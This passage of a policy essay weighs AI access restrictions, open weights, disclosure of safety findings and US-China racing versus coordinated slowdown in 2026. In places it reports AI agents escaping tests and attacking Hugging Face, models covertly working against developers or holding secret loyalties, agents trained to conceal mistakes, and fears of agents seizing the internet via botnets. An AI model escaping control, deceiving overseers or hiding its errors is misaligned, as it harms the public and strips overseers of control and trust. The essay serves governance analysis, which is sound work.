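A few months is very little time for some of this work. By one count, the patches that followed Project Glasswing numbered only about 7% of the flaws its partners had found. Even if the partners made all those patches within four months, fixing the remaining flaws at that rate would take more than four years. The actual time could be much shorter, because one patch can repair several flaws and developers may find faster ways to make patches. But a delay of four to seven months will help most where defenders start early and concentrate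 on the most dangerous flaws.

Toner expects her strategy to fail, and AI-aided attacks to cause huge damage, if several threats arrive at once or if defences take much longer to build than the buffer lasts. She limits her argument to misuse. She is less confident that adaptation would protect people from an AI that escaped control, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

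The short lag between closed and open-weight models has different implications for power concentration. A company whose model has open-weight rivals after four months no longer has exclusive access to that level of capability, but by then it may have a better model. Nobody can dominate the others with a four-month lead if it gives little advantage, but if AI begins to improve very quickly, such a lead might be enough for a coup, and publishing an older model would not prevent it.

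### Washington's order of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to selected organisations. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for all customers.

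Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, according to a US official, the order came from the Commerce Department. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier controls had covered chips and chipmaking tools.

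Policymakers who are considering such a restriction should answer five questions, and the June order illustrates why each matters.

1. Which capability is dangerous? Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details, and that the only evidence it received was a verbal account of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the government restricted one company's product and left the capability on sale elsewhere. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more. Officials also had a good reason to worry about bypasses, since anyone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards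 would have something close to Mythos 5.

2. Who should lose access? The government chose foreign nationals, which is a poor test of who is dangerous. An American criminal was outside the order, while a security engineer from an allied country was within it. Companies would also have had to find every internal tool and automated agent that passed a foreign employee's requests to the models.

3. How long should it last? Anthropic announced no end date, though by October it was offering successors to both models. If open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, an open equivalent of the June models could appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A restriction that outlasts the gap mostly burdens law-abiding users, who would be the only ones still without the capability.

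4. Who holds the capability in the meantime? Before the order, the members of Glasswing, which included the US government, had access to Anthropic's most capable cyber model, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The order's wording would have left the new models to Americans. In practice, Anthropic closed them to all its customers and kept them itself, which protects against misuse but leaves the developer with the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

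5. Who checks the holder? Here the restriction was weakest. The government acted by letter, without publishing its evidence. Anthropic had called for greater federal oversight, including a power to block models with unacceptable risks, only two days earlier. It wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The last question matters more because Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. LBC reports that the dispute was easing by June, and there is no good evidence that the order was retaliation. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order on security grounds, writing that "some things are simply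 more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". But a government that can switch off a company's main product without publishing its reasons could use that power to punish a refusal. The order might look like a sensible precaution under the misuse framing, but under the structural framing it shows how access control can give unchecked power to the body that administers it.

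In their later essay, written before the June order, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal government processes. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification should be. The order clearly had the first two. The third is debatable, since export control is an established legal power, though officials were not known to have used it this way before.

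### The dispute over open weights

The June order also strengthened the argument for open weights. A foreign business that relied on Fable 5 lost it the same day, but one that had downloaded a model could have gone on using it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that open weights let users modify a model for their own needs and make collaboration easier. Open weights are a remedy for structural risk for countries that depend on a few foreign developers, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model.

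The main objection to publishing a model is that nobody can withdraw it, even if someone discovers that it can help to make a weapon. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass and that no company controls access to them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when high-performance models run on local hardware, nobody can detect people who use them to develop weapons of mass destruction, so it considers safeguards modelled on nuclear nonproliferation insufficient. Filtering the training data would reduce this danger but not remove it.

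Open weights may also spread power less evenly than their supporters hope. Everyone can download the same file, but a company with 30,000 chips can run far more copies of the model than a university with 30, and can use those copies to build the next model. Open weights therefore protect users better against losing access to a model than against competitors with more chips.

A national ban on publishing weights would have limited effect. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open models that AISI compared with closed ones, come from Chinese companies. If the United States banned American developers from publishing weights, people could still download the Chinese models, and more of the world might come to depend on them. Other countries would have to join the ban for it to work, so the problem of who would organise the agreement arises again.

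The case for keeping model weights closed is strongest for specific capabilities that could cause mass death and against which defences are poor. It is weaker for general-purpose models that are only slightly better at writing code or persuasive text than those already available. A release is best judged by how much it adds to what an attacker can already download, because withholding a model that adds nothing does not make anyone safer.

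### Between one holder and everyone

Several options lie between a single holder and publication. The entries in this table are judgments.

| Option | Effect on misuse | Effect on power concentration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Gives defenders time before the public has access | Ends exclusive use of each model, at a pace the developer chooses | The developer may keep a newer model for itself |
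| Vetted access for defenders | Helps them repair flaws before attackers have equal tools | Spreads the capability to perhaps a few hundred organisations | Hospitals and schools may lack the staff to use it |
| Sharing among states | Little benefit, and more places from which thieves could steal the model | Makes it harder for one state to dominate the others | Each state could still use the model against its own citizens |
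| Audits of developers | Find weak vetting and poor security | Find secret loyalties and suspicious use by insiders | Auditors need someone with the power to act on their findings |

Staged release and vetted access complement each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried versions of both, mostly to reduce misuse. Neither measure lets outsiders see what the company does with its own strongest model, which is the main concern in the coup analysis. A company could widen access carefully and still have an executive who privately uses a version without safeguards.

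Audits are the only option in the table that directly checks for this problem. They would need a wider scope than Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, which concerns models that covertly work against their developer. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would also have to consider whether a model was covertly working for someone at the developer, perhaps the person who hired the auditor. That requires records of who trained the model and who used it without safeguards, an auditor whom the company's leaders cannot dismiss, and a court, regulator or independent board that can act on a bad result.

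Sharing among states has the weakest support. Like shared oversight, it could reduce accidents by giving states less to fear from a rival's success. But the leading state would have to give up part of its lead, and the United States was willing to exclude even its allies' citizens in the June order. Several governments could more realistically start by testing a model jointly while the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic says the US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

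The best combination of restriction and wide access depends on the capability. For models that can help engineer viruses, a long restriction is reasonable if several independent bodies oversee those with access and governments use the time to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines. For models that can find software flaws, defenders should get access first and the public within months, because attackers will soon have similar tools. For models that only make ordinary work faster, there is little reason to restrict access.

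Any body that restricts access to an AI model should publish an expiry date for the restriction, the defences it wants in place by then, and the names of those who must build them. If the defences are not ready by that date, officials would have to justify an extension publicly. That would make it harder for a temporary precaution to become a permanent privilege for those who already have the model.

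## Publishing safety findings or keeping them secret

Restricting a model gives defenders time, but they can use that time only if somebody tells them what to defend against. Accident remedies need openness too. When a developer describes how its agents escaped from a test, other developers can look for the same gap. But the description may also help attackers exploit the gap, so people who worry about misuse may want it kept secret.

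### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research reduces misuse and when it makes misuse worse. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, said that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of the students noted that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

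Shevlane and Dafoe replied that what works for software may not work elsewhere. The effect of publishing a finding depends mainly on these conditions:

- **Whether attackers would have got it anyway**, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another.
- **Whether attackers can use it.** Publication helps most those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves.
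- **Whether defenders already know.** A warning about an obvious danger adds little.
- **Whether a fix exists**, and how many more people will look for one after publication.
- **How fast the fix spreads.** The owner of a website can repair it for all its visitors at once, but a new lock protects only one door.

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A flaw affects 1,000 systems. If the finder reports it, the vendor writes a fix within a month, after which the number of unfixed systems halves each month (a fast fix) or falls by 5% each month (a slow one). If the finder tells nobody, there is no fix, but attackers may still discover the flaw. The table gives the expected exposure over a year, counting one unit for each month that an unfixed system faces attackers who know about the flaw.

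| Attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw | Fix | Publish at once | Tell the vendor, publish with the fix | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fast | 2,000 | 1,100 | 5,540 |
| 10% | Slow | 9,190 | 8,290 | 5,540 |
| 50% | Slow | 9,190 | 8,690 | 11,000 |
| 10% | None possible | 12,000 | Not applicable | 5,540 |

Telling the vendor first is clearly best if the fix spreads fast. If it spreads slowly, keeping the flaw secret is better, unless attackers are likely to find it themselves. A vendor could also release the fix without explaining it, but attackers can often compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

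### Software, locks, viruses and models

Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover one on their own. These facts favour publishing a flaw after a short delay. The case for doing so is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020, because AI models now find flaws much faster than vendors repair them, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows.

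Other fields lack quick fixes. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In biology, there is still no vaccine against HIV, so research that helps people make a virus of that kind would do little to help defenders. If doctors could develop a treatment in reasonable time, the case for publishing would be stronger.

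The developer of a closed AI model can change it for every customer at once, but repairing one weakness often leaves related ones, and the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. If a model's weights are public, no repair can reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

Some AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories.

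The paper's appendix applies the same reasoning to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. In accidents the technology itself is at fault, so researchers can sometimes fix it before they publish.

### What kind of finding it is

Some findings are much more useful to attackers than others. The entries in this table are judgments based on the conditions above.

| Finding | What defenders gain | What attackers or rivals gain | Sensible default |
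|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for making models safer | Every developer can adopt them | Sometimes a more capable model | Publish |
| Descriptions of failures | Other developers can check for the same fault | Little, if the account omits the steps for repeating an attack | Publish soon, without those steps |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Governments and likely victims know what to prepare for | Knowledge of which model to steal, and perhaps of how to draw out its skills | Publish the conclusions; give the methods to vetted evaluators |
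| Ways round safeguards | Developers can repair their models | A working attack | Tell the affected developers; later publish only that the problem exists |

Even the first row has exceptions, because attackers can use some defensive tools too. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news, also built a detector for its output. When they used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

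Safety methods can also improve a model's performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training on human feedback. Tests carry a similar risk, because evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability and some of their techniques can also be used to improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

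Anderljung and Hazell suggest that researchers withhold findings that would do more harm than good, that conferences and journals review the ethics of submissions, and that governments consider secrecy orders on patents in extreme cases. They describe such measures as blunt.

### Secrecy for other reasons

Developers have reasons to keep safety findings secret besides keeping them from attackers. A filter that stops misuse without annoying honest customers makes a product better, so its owner may want to hide the design from competitors. Secrecy can also hide negligence. Readers cannot tell whether a company removed a paragraph from a report because it would help a hacker or because it would embarrass a manager. Such removals also deprive regulators of information they need to decide whether the company should have foreseen a harm.

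Competition also affects who should receive a safety method. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. Suppose that a new technique halves the speed lost for each unit of safety. The same reasoning as before gives these results:

| Who has the technique | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 |
| The trailing team only | 0.27 |
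| Both teams | 0.8 |
| The leader only | 1 |

A technique that makes safety easier to achieve also lets a team go faster at the same level of safety, so sharing it makes the trailing team a stronger challenger. The leader is therefore safest if it keeps the technique to itself, although sharing it is much better than having no technique.

That is a weak argument for secrecy in practice, because the model includes only disasters caused by the winner. Any developer's agents can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A developer cannot use a safety technique it has never heard of. Developers also cannot be sure who is ahead.

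### What rival states could study together

States have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in such cooperation on AI. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They then consider four areas of research:

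| Area | Why cooperation may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much compute a training run used | It mostly confirms claims that a state has already made | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | They write down what all sides already know | States bend the standards to their own advantage |
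| Infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster | All partners can see how the others use it | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false content reveal little that is sensitive | Cyber tests expose national weaknesses, and some techniques improve a rival's models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but don't rule out the other two. For verification, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be found. Another safeguard comes from the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

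The paper compares risks but not benefits, so it cannot show which projects are most worthwhile. Its ranking is plausible for incident standards, because states can agree on what counts as an incident and whom to tell without revealing how any model works. Detailed reports of particular incidents would be more sensitive.

Some international cooperation on AI safety is already happening. Since 2017, Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers. The World Internet Conference report on frontier AI had one leader from Beijing and one from Cambridge. It relied on public information and left out military uses, which made cooperation easier. It also found that countries were particularly poorly prepared to share information about risks with each other.

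### Disclosure in 2026

Frontier developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. The cards are useful because developers see a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone else, but each company largely decides what its card includes.

The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face attack went further. OpenAI gave the dates of the warnings it had missed, and it reported the software flaws its agents had used so the vendor could fix them. The detailed reports appeared 36 days after OpenAI first disclosed its models' role, close to the usual delay for disclosing a software flaw. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, so outsiders have to trust that it had good reasons for anything it removed.

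Companies also share some findings directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement among its members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Private exchange warns those who can act on a finding, but it leaves out developers that are not members, and the public cannot check how the companies respond.

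The European Commission can compel companies to give it information they will not publish. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' advice, and how they monitor use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies can be fined for misleading answers and the Commission can go on to evaluate a model itself.

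In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the binding requests. Several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient. It cites an account by Euronews that Constantin's own outlet had not verified. If the account is right, the companies' voluntary disclosures after the summer's incidents left out information that the regulator wanted.

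The reach of these powers is uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers dispute this. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament also warn that the rules do not cover research and testing. If they are right, a developer could lawfully keep quiet about failures at the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened. The Commission says that providers have already given it information, but it declined to give details, so other developers have learned nothing from the answers.

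### Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

The following procedure applies Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions to a single finding. The delays depend on the case.

| Step | What to decide | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the finding | Separate the existence of the problem, its cause, the repair, and the steps or code that reproduce it | Releasing everything or nothing |
| 2. Ask who gains | Who could use each part but would not have found it alone? | Thinking only of the most capable attackers, who may already know |
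| 3. Find the repairers | Who has to act, and how long will they need? | Issuing a warning that nobody can act on |
| 4. Choose the audience | Start with those who can make the repair; add other developers, regulators and the public as the risk allows | Letting the managers responsible for a failure decide alone |
| 5. Set a date | Match the delay to the repair, and shorten it if attacks begin | Copying the one-month delay used for software, or setting no date |
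| 6. Review what stays secret | Have someone outside the company check the reasons | Leaving an old restriction in place after the danger has passed |

Researchers also often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If five teams each publish because they expect the other four to, the result becomes public even though all five would have preferred to withhold it.

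If a developer discovers that a common training method teaches agents to conceal their mistakes, the developer should publish the fault, its cause and any fix within weeks, even if this makes its own models look bad. Attackers gain little from this information, and every developer that uses the method needs it.

If a developer's testers find a way round safeguards that works on its own models, rivals' models and open-weight models, it should tell the other developers and the regulator within days. Once the closed models are repaired, it can tell the public that the problem exists. It should keep the details of the method secret for longer, because no repair will reach the open-weight copies. An outside reviewer should check every few months whether attackers have found the method, and if they have, the developer should warn likely victims at once.

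## Racing ahead of hostile states or agreeing to slow down

Rival states can agree on how to report AI incidents without agreeing on how fast to build AI. People who worry about rivalry between states recommend two opposite remedies on speed. Some recommend racing to build stronger AI before a hostile state does, usually while denying that state the chips it would need. Others recommend agreeing with rivals to limit how quickly developers make AI more capable, so that safety research has time to catch up.

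Supporters of racing apply the misuse framing to states. They want to keep a hostile government from gaining a lead in AI because they fear it would use that lead to coerce or attack other countries. Supporters of slowing down apply the structural framing. They expect any government to take risks if it fears falling behind, so they think much of the danger would remain even if the rival state had friendlier leaders.

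### A game for two states

Suppose two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or slow down. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, where x is the value of racing while the other state slows.

| | The other state slows | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | x | 1 |

If x = 5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed.

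When x = 3, neither state wants to race if its rival slows, but each still fears slowing alone. Let p be the probability that the other state slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so slowing is at least as good as racing when p is at least 50%. In this game, which game theorists call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, two states that both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because each doubts that the other will slow.

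The value of x depends partly on whether the winner can control what it has built. If the prize is worth 5, but the winner loses control of its AI with probability q and then gets nothing, racing alone is worth 5(1 − q), which falls below 4 once q passes 20%. By the same comparison as before, slowing is worthwhile when p is at least 1/(5q).

| Chance of losing control (q) | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to slow before slowing pays |
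|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | Slowing never pays |
| 20% | 4 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 67% |
| 40% | 3 | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 25% |

The game the states are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about accidents. Two advisers who agree about China's intentions could still recommend opposite remedies if one puts the chance of losing control at 10% and the other at 40%.

One government that thinks the danger is low is enough to start a race. If one state believes that q is 10%, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes q is 40% then gets 0 from slowing and 1 from racing, so it races too, even though it thinks the danger is greater. An agreement requires both governments to take the danger seriously and each to know that the other does.

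With these numbers, losing control and letting the rival win are both worth 0, but a government might reasonably think losing control is far worse. If it counted losing control as −5, racing alone would be worth 5 − 10q, and the threshold would fall from 20% to 10%.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about 2030, and thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He feared that China would catch up by stealing American companies' work and building computing power quickly. His remedy was a large American lead. He thought this would also help with safety, because a country a year or two ahead, unlike one only a month or two ahead, could spend some of that time making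 its systems safe. He also thought that once China saw it would lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a related reason for limiting China's access to chips. He said that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would find it rational to keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value. He saw no conflict between fearing a race and supporting chip controls.

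American officials still argue this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some critics of racing doubt that the prize for winning is so large. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that chip controls have slowed China but won't stop it from eventually building very powerful AI. The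 Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built a model that outperformed several leading American ones with a fraction of the computing power. If the winner's exclusive control lasts only a year or two, the prize is worth much less than Aschenbrenner assumed, unless the winner uses that time to disarm its rival.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that the gains from winning could be enormous, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first, and developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. Even the winner would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, so cooperation is possible as well as desirable. That conclusion depends on both governments sharing Katzke and Futerman's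 view of the dangers, and the confident government in the game above does not share it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, questions whether both sides are racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing superintelligence in the way that American supporters of a race described. He warned that talk of a race could help to create one. This is an argument about p, because if officials in Washington wrongly believe that China will never slow down, they will race even in a game where mutual restraint was possible.

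*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that Amodei's earlier writing ignores the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like aggression to another. Both objections would be much weaker if China were already committed to winning. Bessent attributes China's weak demand for the H200 to its efforts to build its own chips. Those efforts could be part of a race for superintelligence, but they could also reflect an ordinary wish not to depend on a rival.

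### The case for slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world lacks such tools.

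The request is narrower than many headlines suggested. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supports it and points out that it calls for preparation, not a change of pace now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same terms as the game with x = 5.

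Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must improve AI more slowly. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and the second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

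Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger systems. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways. If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used it well, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

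1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

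Amodei's plan keeps part of the racing remedy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on China's access to chips and stronger protection against model theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

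In the game, Amodei's combination makes sense if chip controls reduce what China could win by racing and China still believes the United States will slow down. The second condition is hard to meet. In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he notes it did not test political leaders. He recommends emphasising what both sides could lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes a Global Times article that called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from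 global governance.

Opponents in the United States make different objections. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules on pacing would protect established companies, because newcomers can't afford to comply. This is a serious objection to audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionately more. It applies less to a limit on the pace of frontier development, which would bind Anthropic and OpenAI first.

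TheBlaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international body would import foreign restrictions on speech, and notes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over dangers that did not materialise. That false alarm is a good reason to demand evidence for new warnings. But the 2019 warnings were predictions about what people might do with a text generator, whereas the attack on Hugging Face actually happened. A treaty could also limit the size or speed of training runs without regulating what models may say.

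### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not agreed to limit the pace of development. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials thought such talks would also give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

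At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

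When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability" in their wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

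The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentions human control but no specific military limits. The idea extends a November 2024 pledge by Xi and President Biden that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

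| Commitment | When | What the two governments have not defined |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | September | What counts as an incident, what each side must tell the other, and who answers |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Whether it will cover the pace of development |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November, according to Bessent | Which actions are "major", whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation, and who checks |

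In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) immediately noticed the gaps in the incident channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure without anyone having ordered an attack.

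A hotline between the United States and China also needs rules in each country that make developers report quickly, because a government can pass on only what companies have found out and reported. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its models' role ten days after the break-in began, so an American official could not have told China about it in the first week.

The wording on military decisions is also vague. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision and of "major" actions in the same sentence, so it is unclear whether a drone that chooses its own target would break the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

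A hotline is easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development because it helps both states even if both are racing. It makes an accident less likely to start a war without reducing the leading state's advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. China's objection to the chip rule of 16 November makes talks harder, since Chinese officials and scholars describe the controls as an obstacle to better relations.

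Even agreements on familiar dangers, such as military accidents, take time. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States wanted strategic stability and was not trying to strangle China. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) also reports that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly, partly because of disagreements between American officials. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

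The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development at their September talks. It did not expect a treaty but thought it would be foolish not to explore the opportunity.

### What would show that slowing can be verified

An agreement to slow down does not need perfect inspectors. If a state races in secret, there is a probability d that its rival finds out early enough to start racing as well. The cheater then gets 1 instead of 5, so cheating is worth 5 − 4d on average. If d is above 25%, cheating is worth less than the 4 the state would get from keeping the agreement, even if it is certain to keep control of its AI.

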